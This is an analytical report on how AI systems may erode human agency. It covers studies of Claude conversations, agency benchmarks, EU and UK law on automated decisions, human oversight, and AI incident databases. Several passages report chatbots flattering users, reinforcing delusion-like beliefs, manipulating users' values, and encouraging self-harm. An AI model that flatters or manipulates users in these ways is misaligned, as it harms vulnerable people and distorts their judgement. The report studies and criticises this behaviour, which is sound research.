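A change in topics explains only part of this increase. Among the rated conversations, personal subjects became more common and software development became less common, but disempowerment potential also rose within the high-risk subjects.

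A change in users is harder to rule out. Of the four amplifying factors, vulnerability increased most, and moderate cases reached about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to give ratings. Longer conversations could also have raised the rate, because the model assessed everything up to the message the user had rated.

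Sharma and colleagues also suggest that better models may have left users with fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. Complaints did become rarer, as the share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. But if nothing else had changed, this would have increased the share of risky conversations by at most about a tenth, for example from 4% to 4.4%. That seems too little to explain a sharp rise.

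The rise also roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it happened over several months, and a new model should produce a more sudden jump. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models.

Models can differ enough to produce such a change. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured behaviours linked to delusions, including "grand significance". On that behaviour, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 45.1 and its newer GPT-5.4 scored 6.7, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22.3. Replacing the model could therefore change a company's rate of distortion severalfold, even if its users behaved as before.

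By contrast, signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs reached about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025 and then partly declined, which doesn't fit a steady growth in deference.

### Conversations and people

The study doesn't link conversations from the same person, so its rates can't show whether severe conversations are spread across many people or concentrated in a few. If 1,000 people each had 1,300 conversations with a chatbot in a year, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean 1,000 severe conversations. Each person might have one, or ten people might have a hundred each. The second case would suggest lasting dependence much more strongly.

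For the same reason, the study can't show whether someone's hundredth conversation differs from her first. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions compound, because a person who acts on false beliefs or values that aren't her own ends up in situations she would not have chosen. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They call for interviews, analysis across several conversations and randomised trials. These could also show whether advice changed what people did, as the experiments on chatbot advice can.

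Anthropic later sampled another million conversations from March and April 2026, leaving about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of these guidance conversations, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

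The high figure for relationships is consistent with the earlier study, although sycophancy is only one source of disempowerment and the company was again assessing its own product. Filtering for unique users keeps a few heavy users from dominating the results, but it also removes the repeat visits that could show whether anyone's reliance was growing.

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others could rate different chatbots in the same way. Other researchers have studied the subject without repeating the measurement. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from a public collection that ends in May 2024. This line of work includes a type of failure called the "Confidence Trap", which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines as a chatbot presenting incorrect information with unwarranted certainty and the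 user accepting it. That resembles belief distortion, but it also covers everyday factual errors, and the models were much older, so its frequency would not confirm or refute the rates for Claude.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) uses the study's categories in teaching. It proposes that students should encounter AI distortions first-hand to learn to resist them, but has not yet shown that this works better than explaining the distortions.

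### Testing whether assistants support agency

Researchers without access to private conversations can test the assistants directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, language models simulate users' requests and grade the replies on six behaviours that bear on human agency. The assistants it tested in 2025 showed low to moderate support for agency, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an overall score can hide a weakness in one of the areas that Sharma and colleagues studied.

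A newer test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), also found relatively low scores for user agency and cognition. Models were particularly bad at staying out of users' planning and at giving information in a way that preserved users' autonomy. In emotional conversations, they often encouraged healthy coping, but did poorly on some criteria for avoiding secrecy, continued engagement and claims to understand the user as nobody else does. The test did not cover the modes some companies offer for learners and children, which may do better.

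An assistant's replies show how it treats a user's judgement, but not how months of that treatment affect the user. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether repeated support leaves people more, equally or less able to act on their own. Its suggested warning signs include fewer independent attempts, greater distress when the assistant is unavailable, and repeated delegation of decisions that the person could reasonably make. A company could look for repeated delegation by linking each user's conversations. It would have to ask users about their independent attempts, because the chatbot's records don't include, for example, a difficult message that someone wrote and sent without its help.

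## European law on when a recommendation counts as a decision

EU law gives people a right not to have a machine alone make certain important decisions about them. If the housing official stops reading files before she signs them, that right may not protect the applicants in practice. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. A newer law, the AI Act, requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems effectively, but its oversight duties do not apply yet.

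### What a signature changes

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, they can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

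Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It would apply if the housing office let its software refuse applications on its own. If an official has to sign each refusal, the office can argue that a person made the decision, even if she signed 200 of them in an afternoon. On a literal reading, an applicant would have fewer rights when an official signs without looking at the case than when no official is involved. The office would also have a reason to keep paying an official who contributes nothing to the decision.

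European data protection authorities stated in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their part was much more than symbolic.

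That covers obvious shams. It is harder to classify an official who has the authority and competence to disagree but has gradually stopped using them.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A score estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan, from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, the lenders, made the decisions.

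OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The judges saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the lender could not explain that logic because it didn't know it. They therefore asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

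In December 2023 the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the court considered that word broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Second, the decision must be solely automated, which was true of the score because software produced it. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. This condition was met because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

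The lender's behaviour mattered only for the third condition. The CJEU did not examine whether anyone at the bank had thought about OQ's application, because the court considered that a decision had already been made when SCHUFA's software produced the score. Careful review by a loan officer would not have made the score any less automated. It would have helped SCHUFA only if the officer had departed from low scores often enough that they no longer played what the court called a "determining role".

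This kind of scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, even if no one complains. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law provided an exception, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to them to decide whether it did.

### Evidence that a lender draws strongly on a score

The CJEU did not set a percentage. "Almost all cases" describes what the Wiesbaden court found about banks, and a court could find that a score plays a determining role at a lower rate. The phrase also covers only cases with a low score, where the rate can differ greatly from the overall acceptance rate.

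Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and treats each applicant's score as a recommendation to grant or refuse the loan. The score is too low in 100 cases, and the bank refuses 97 of them. The score is high enough in the other 900, but the bank refuses 300 of those for other reasons, such as an unstable income. The bank has followed 697 of the 1,000 recommendations, or about 70%, but it almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

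Now suppose the housing official receives 950 recommendations to grant and 50 to refuse. She signs every grant, but reads the other 50 files closely and grants those too. Her acceptance rate is 95%, the same as the reported figure for Spanish police, although no applicant has lost anything because of a recommendation. An overall rate is therefore poor evidence either way. A court would learn more from the share of unfavourable recommendations that people follow.

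Even if a bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores, that does not prove that the scores caused the refusals. Loan officers might have refused the same people after seeing their missed payments. A better test compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should be very similar in other respects. If the bank refuses 30% of those just above it and 97% of those just below, the score probably explains most of the difference. If the refusal rates are 30% and 35%, the score has little influence near the cut-off. The comparison works only if nothing else changes at the same score, and it needs plenty of applicants close to the cut-off.

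A court could also look at how long reviewers spend on each file, whether they have information the software lacks, and what happens to those who disagree with it. This evidence would not necessarily show whether reviewers still exercise their own judgement. A bank's managers might study a score carefully, conclude that it predicts better than their staff, and tell staff to follow it. That is delegation, but the bank still draws strongly on the score. Article 22 protects the applicant, so the reviewer's state of mind matters only as far as it affects the applicant.

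It is also unclear how the test applies to gradual change. Officials might weigh every case when their office introduces the software in January, but sign its recommendations automatically by December. At some point the recommendations would start to play a determining role and Article 22 would apply, even though the software, the rules and the signatures had not changed. The office would need to measure officials' reliance on the recommendations repeatedly to know when that happened.

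### Later cases

Austria's highest administrative court applied the SCHUFA judgment later in December 2023. The public employment service wanted to use software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups that would receive different support. Counsellors had the final say, and a lower court had ruled that this kept the system outside Article 22. The higher court overturned that ruling and sent the case back, because the lower court needed to establish how far the estimates determined what the counsellors did.

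The housing office both runs its software and makes the decisions, whereas SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. The CJEU relied partly on the gap in protection that this separation created. That argument is weaker for the housing office, which has all the information itself and can explain its system to applicants. The Austrian case suggests that courts may apply the test within a single organisation anyway.

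The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025 in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, an authority or a court has to weigh them against her right to know. The ruling makes it easier to challenge a score, but because the check was fully automated, the court did not decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22.

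Neither ruling would help much with VioGén, because a separate EU directive governs how the police process personal data to prevent crime. That directive has its own restriction on solely automated decisions, which the CJEU has not yet interpreted in the way it interpreted Article 22 in SCHUFA.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

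This definition directly covers the sham signature. It also focuses on the person who signs, whereas the SCHUFA test focuses on how much the score affects the outcome. An official who reads every file and agrees with the software each time is meaningfully involved under the UK test. A court applying SCHUFA might need more evidence to reach the same conclusion, because from outside the software appears to settle every case.

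The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available data and take other factors into account. If they routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance treats a high acceptance rate as a reason to ask for more evidence. But reviewers could produce that evidence by pasting a standard sentence into each file, as Kentucky's judges may have done when they had to justify departing from the default.

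Failing the test now has weaker consequences in the UK. Organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A UK lender therefore has less reason than an EU one to claim that a person was involved, or to employ someone just to sign off on automated decisions.

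### Attempts to amend Article 22

The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposed Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a rule allowing such decisions under certain conditions. These conditions are largely the existing exceptions, but a company could rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision.

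Critics thought the change of form mattered too. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, wrote that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also saw the proposal as a shift away from prohibition.

Member state governments, meeting in the Council, were less keen on the new form. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. By April, a lobbying letter, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the Council's second draft hardly differed from current law. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again says that people have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but its explanatory text still states that a company may automate a decision that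 a human could also take.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that negotiations can begin only after that. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two sides agree on a text.

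Both the Commission's wording and the May draft keep the word "solely", so neither would settle how much human involvement is enough. A wider contract exception could still make the question less important for lenders. If a bank could openly automate its refusals, as long as a human was available to applicants who object, it would gain little by pretending that a loan officer had decided.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

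Article 22 applies when human involvement is missing, while Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to make human involvement effective in high-risk systems. These include systems that help decide who gets public benefits or credit, and systems that estimate for the police who may become a victim of crime. The housing official's system would almost certainly be high-risk. VioGén's would be too if it counts as AI, which is less clear for software that adds up preset weights. Polyp detection software falls under the rules for medical devices, and ordinary music feeds are not on the high-risk list.

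Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output in any particular case, and stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names.

An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still show it. A provider could describe the bias in the manual, add a reminder to verify each recommendation, and claim to have enabled the housing official to remain aware of it, although neither training nor reminders stopped Skitka's students from showing it. For some biometric identification systems, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. Adding a second crew member did not help Skitka's students either, but those pairs worked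 together, and independent checks might work better.

Much of what determines whether the official thinks about a file is outside the provider's control. The Act leaves these factors to deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The housing office would break this rule if a supervisor restored every recommendation the official changed, because the official would have no authority. But the Act sets no maximum number of files per day and does not forbid an override form that takes ten minutes to fill in. It also does not require the office to measure how often officials accept wrong recommendations, or to check whether they can still do the work unaided.

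A regulator could still demand more of providers under the existing text. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a provider whose test users miss most planted errors would have trouble claiming that they can. How much "effectively" requires will depend on technical standards, regulators and eventually courts.

None of them will have cases to work with for a while. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through another part of the Omnibus package, which National Law Review identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. White & Case, a law firm, reports that the amendment was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates:

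| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Public benefits, credit scoring, police risk assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Unlike the proposed changes to Article 22, this postponement is already law. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* distinguishes the two parts of the package, which are easy to confuse because both are called Omnibus.

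### Green's objection to human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. The 41 policies he reviewed expect people to catch an algorithm's mistakes and override it when they should. He argues that the evidence shows people mostly cannot do this. They defer to wrong recommendations and override correct ones, and neither explanations nor instructions reliably help.

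On this view, oversight rules can make matters worse, because a government that might have rejected a faulty risk tool can justify adopting it on the grounds that an official will have the final say. If the tool then harms someone, the official takes the blame for failing at a task that few people could do, while the agency that bought the tool and the company that built it escape responsibility.

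Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show with evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. For the housing office, this would mean testing officials with planted errors before the launch, and it could mean not buying the system.

People sometimes oversee algorithms well, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County and the judge in the randomised American trial did. These examples count against assuming that oversight always fails. They are consistent with Green's argument, though, because he asks agencies for evidence that oversight works in their own setting, and such evidence exists for these two settings.

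In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, including to treat people with dignity, to have someone who can answer for a decision, and to slow a process down. If the housing office refuses a woman support, she may want a person to have heard her case, even if the software is more accurate. But this justifies involving an official only if the official considers the case, because one who signs without reading it gives the applicant neither an accurate check nor a hearing.

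In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, which discusses Article 14, Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, and wants institutions designed on that assumption. His proposals include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve, and having some decisions made collectively. Limited terms could help against slow erosion in particular, because a new overseer has not yet had months of uneventful cases that might lead her to stop checking. But she may also know less about the work, and the gauge experiment suggests that poor monitoring can begin long before a term ends.

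## Harm taxonomies and incident databases

Many harm taxonomies have a category that covers loss of human agency, but incident databases have no good way to record it. Taxonomies can include harms that nobody has yet observed, whereas databases collect reports of things that have happened. Most definitions of an incident require an event, or at least a harm of a listed kind, and an official who gradually stops weighing cases and defers to an algorithm may cause neither.

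Databases also use taxonomies to label their entries. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, hosts several taxonomies but has not applied any of them to all its entries. Databases can label only the reports they have accepted, so a category for lost agency could stay almost empty however common the problem was.

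### Where taxonomies place loss of agency

The MIT AI Risk Repository draws on 74 frameworks and sorts most of the 1,725 risks they describe into 24 categories. Two of these make up its human-computer interaction domain. Category 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust or depend on AI in ways that harm them, such as someone who follows a chatbot's advice in a medical emergency. Category 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who hand key decisions to AI systems, and systems whose decisions reduce human control. It lists possible results such as feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or "becoming cognitively enfeebled".

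The housing official who signs without reading could go in either category, because the definition of 5.1 includes compromised autonomy as a possible result of over-reliance. Category 5.2 also includes handing over decisions, which may be delegation rather than a loss of agency. Two people labelling the same reports could easily produce different counts for the two categories.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine main types and 69 subtypes. More than 25 volunteers developed the taxonomy for AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, and tested it by labelling the repository's entries. One main type, "Autonomy", includes losing the ability to make one's own decisions, but also losing control of one's identity or creative work. Impersonation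 and copying are much easier to report than a gradual decline in how much people use their own judgement, so a high count of autonomy harms could consist mostly of deepfakes and copyright disputes.

Two older taxonomies classify the problem differently. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy for language models, which the MIT categories extend, lists over-reliance among the harms of human-computer interaction and has no separate category for loss of agency. Shelby and colleagues, who surveyed 172 papers on the harms of algorithmic systems, list loss of agency as an interpersonal harm, alongside privacy violations and technology-facilitated abuse. That grouping fits agency lost through monitoring or manipulation by others better than agency lost through repeatedly accepting advice one asked for.

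### How experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 MIT categories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level was over the next five years. For example, an expert might put 5% on negligible, 15% on minor, 40% on substantial, 30% on severe and 10% on catastrophic. The mean severity would then be

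(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.40) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.10) = 3.25

Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks in a scenario where organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks, so it scored no higher than the fifth risk's 3.44. It was also not among the five risks that experts most often named as top-three concerns, and 21.6% of experts named the fifth of those.

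Experts still thought loss of agency could lead to catastrophe, meaning something like more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. In a second scenario, where organisations and governments take practical, cost-effective measures, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Loss of agency was not among the five risks that stayed above 10%, so its estimated chance was between 5% and 10%.

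Over-reliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but 8th by how often experts named it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside experts' own fields may have stood out to them more, or that the severity scale did not measure something they cared about.

The second explanation seems especially plausible for loss of agency, because the scale doesn't measure it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists the ten areas in which experts assessed harm. They include physical harm, financial loss, privacy, human and civil rights, and democratic norms, but not people's capacity to judge for themselves. If a million officials signed accurate recommendations without reading them, nobody would die or lose money, so an expert might reasonably rate the harm as negligible.

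Experts who explained their ratings for loss of agency often pointed to other harms it might cause. One cited losses of more than $10,000 that had already occurred. Another expected more suicides as people came to depend on AI for emotional support. The ratings therefore reflect how severe experts think the consequences could be, but give little evidence of how much they think the loss of agency itself matters.

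A five-year horizon may also be too short for a harm that develops over a career. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture severe harm from a security failure than from gradual social change. They also note that the participants specialized in AI risk, may worry about it more than other experts do, and had no record of accurate forecasting.

Participants disagreed about who should prevent this loss of agency. One held users primarily responsible, because they choose what to delegate and could learn to delegate better. Another assigned primary responsibility to developers, who decide how much room for human choice to build into a system before anyone uses it.

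### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. A report can therefore qualify without proof that the system caused damage.

The database also uses a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, to label some of its entries. Hoffmann and Frase, who wrote the framework, look for someone or something that was harmed and a direct link to an AI system's behaviour. They separate tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of human rights. They also separate harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur.

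The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, words its definition more broadly, to cover "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must be on a list that includes injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, human rights violations, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

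The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| | Must there be an event? | Must there be an identifiable victim? | Must AI have caused it? | Must there be observable damage? |
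|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | People, property or the environment, but not a named person | An alleged link is enough | No, near misses count |
| CSET framework | Not necessarily, as it also covers harm that may yet occur | Yes, a person, group or other entity | Yes, directly | Only for tangible harm |
| OECD | No, a circumstance or series of events is enough | No, harm to a group or community counts | Yes, directly or indirectly | Harm must have occurred, but a rights violation counts |
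| EU AI Act | Yes, an incident or malfunction | No, a breach of a legal obligation can be enough | Yes, directly or indirectly | Serious harm, or a breach of rights obligations |

AIAAIC's definition of an incident is the least suited to slow change. It describes an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This excludes gradual loss of autonomy, even though AIAAIC has a category for lost autonomy. Its repository also records issues as well as incidents, which leaves some room for concerns that do not involve a sudden event.

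### Three cases of lost agency

Three cases show how much these definitions would cover. In the first, a Spanish police officer stops questioning VioGén's risk scores. In the second, a clinic introduces polyp-detection software, and its doctors then find fewer growths when they work without it. In the third, someone consults a chatbot so often that she no longer makes decisions alone. We assume that nobody has yet connected an injury to any of these cases. The table applies each definition as worded, and a regulator or database editor might disagree with the results.

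| Case | AI Incident Database | CSET framework | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer stops questioning scores | Only if a woman suffers harm or narrowly escapes it | Perhaps as harm that may yet occur | Only if it leads to injury or a rights violation | Only after serious harm or a breach of rights obligations |
| Clinic's unaided detection rate falls | Arguably, as near harm to patients | Perhaps as harm that may yet occur | Possibly, if missed growths harm patients as a group | Unlikely without serious harm linked to the software |
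| Chatbot user no longer decides alone | Only if a decision causes harm or nearly does | No clear category | Unlikely, because no listed harm has occurred | No, for the same reason |

The officer may do no harm on most days. If a score is correct, signing it unread protects the woman as well as signing it after an hour's thought. If a score is too low but her partner stays away, the approval is a near miss that the AI Incident Database could accept. But someone would first have to notice the error, and the officer no longer checks the scores. The EU definition would apply only if VioGén's software counts as AI.

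Some of the clinic's patients may be harmed, but nobody can identify which ones. The OECD definition can cover harm to a group, so it wouldn't require their names. It would still require evidence that the software led to harm, and it is uncertain whether the software caused the decline in Poland. The software was also off during the examinations in question, so a regulator looking for a malfunction would find none. However, the OECD's reference to the indirect effects of using AI could cover a habit that persists after the software is switched off.

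The OECD definition admits a "series of events", which covers the chatbot user's hundred conversations, but it also requires a harm on its list. If the advice is good and she is content to follow it, she has not been injured and nobody has violated her rights. A definition could include her only if it counted the loss of her own judgement as a harm. It would also need a way to distinguish her from someone who asks for advice just as often but weighs it carefully.

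### Deaths and an audit in the same database

VioGén is a good test of how well an event-based database covers a system used for years. The AI Incident Database includes material on the killings of women whom the system had assessed and on Eticas's audit. A killing easily meets the database's definition of an incident because it has a date and a victim, and a news report can implicate the software. An audit can allege harm to women, although it is not itself a harmful event.

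Neither kind of report records the officers' habits. A death might result from an officer's deference to the software, bad information, a judge's decision or an error that no officer could have spotted. A researcher who attributed every VioGén death to deference would misclassify the case behind the 2020 judgment, in which officers had overridden the software.

The audit comes closer because Eticas considered whether officers deferred to the system, but Eticas did not interview any of them. Adding the audit to the database makes the allegation easier to find but provides no new evidence for it.

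### What public reports leave out

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two researchers coded each incident for who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. Most incidents arose from how people used the AI rather than from a technical fault, and in most incidents the people harmed were not the users.

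Li and colleagues warn that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in these databases. One of their examples is the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which researchers can measure only over months or years. Their results therefore cannot show that such losses are rare. The study also excluded the OECD's own incident monitor, partly because of the OECD's broader wording and partly because the monitor collects reports automatically, so the results cannot show whether that wording would help.

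The coding method could also hide lost agency in the incidents that were included, because the researchers recorded at most the two most severe harms per incident. If a person relied on a chatbot for every decision and then died after following its advice, the death would be recorded, but her dependence might be left out if another harm was judged more severe.

When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong and the owner had suffered significant harm. This is a sensible way to handle missing facts, but it defines harm by the outcome. An owner who let a chatbot make the same decision would have given up just as much of their own judgement even if a vet later confirmed that the decision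 was right.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built on news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic or widespread harms. A journalist can report a woman's death on the day it happens, but has no event to report when an officer reads slightly less of each file this month than last month.

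Companies' own monitoring may also miss the gradual loss of human agency. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They argue that companies may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects unless the people affected report them. An official who has stopped checking algorithmic recommendations is unlikely to report the change.

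Even if she did report it, the database's maintainers would have to decide what to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one system that affects many people. If 500 officials each sign 200 recommendations without reading them, a database could record one incident, 500 or 100,000. Each figure would be correct under some counting rule, so comparing it with another system's total would mean little.

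### Counting rates instead of stories

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that could handle gradual change better. They borrow from epidemiology, where researchers study disease in populations with many unrecorded cases. An analyst first writes a question specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. She then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods. This matters because reports can increase when a system becomes more dangerous, but also when more people use it or journalists cover it more.

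For housing offices, the question might be how many officials accept a wrong recommendation each year, out of those who see one they could have recognised as wrong. Suppose hidden tests and audits produced these figures.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisably wrong recommendations shown | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Accepted | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 30% |

Officials became better at catching errors, but the software spread to more offices and gave them more errors to catch. A database of individual errors would therefore show the problem more than doubling. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. If the rate had risen to 50%, they would call it "escalating" and recommend an urgent response.

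Their own case study shows why raw counts need careful interpretation. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries represented two cases of harm, while the 2025 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries described one person, but others drew on broader sources, including a statement from OpenAI about numbers of users. A single entry can therefore represent a widespread pattern if someone has measured it and published the result.

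Hardly anyone has quantified lost agency. The classification method needs something to count, but officials lose their judgement gradually, so an analyst would have to count a substitute, such as wrong recommendations accepted or unaided tests failed. Where the plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no classification at all. Most questions about lost agency would probably be unclassifiable today. That label is at least more accurate than an empty database category, which readers may take to mean that the harm doesn't occur.

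### Reasons to keep recording events

Event-based records are easier to verify than a general claim that people are losing their agency. A second researcher can check whether a woman died on a certain date, what risk level the software had given her and what the officer did with it. It is much harder to confirm that the officer had stopped thinking about scores some time in the previous year. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also review reports manually, so they can reject unsupported claims.

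Recording events also makes it easier to compare systems and learn from failures. Mengesha and colleagues point to aviation, nuclear power and the monitoring of medicines, where systematic incident records have improved safety. Investigators in those fields can look for the same fault in several accidents because each record describes a specific event. AI incident databases are less useful for this because their definitions differ and a single entry can represent one case or thousands.

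The strongest argument for focusing on events may be that they help to assign responsibility. The AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Nobody could apply such a deadline to a gradual loss of judgement, because there is no day on which to start counting. A company could also fairly object to a penalty for a harm that nobody can date or trace to a particular product.

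Looser rules would also include false positives. A database that treated a high acceptance rate as evidence of lost agency might list a clinic where doctors follow excellent software and patients benefit. Requiring evidence of harm excludes such cases, but it also misses some people who really have stopped judging for themselves.

An event can sometimes reveal the gradual change behind it. After a death, investigators could examine how often the officer had opened case files over the previous two years and whether colleagues had changed in the same way. Li and colleagues accept that particular incidents may point to a cumulative harm. The drawback is that this kind of investigation starts only after someone has been hurt.

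Reports of near misses would let investigators look for problems earlier. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports, while AI has no widely adopted system for them. A housing office could report every wrong recommendation that an official approved but a later check caught before the applicant lost any money. Each report would describe an event that can be dated, and if officials missed a rising share of errors, that would show they were becoming less careful.

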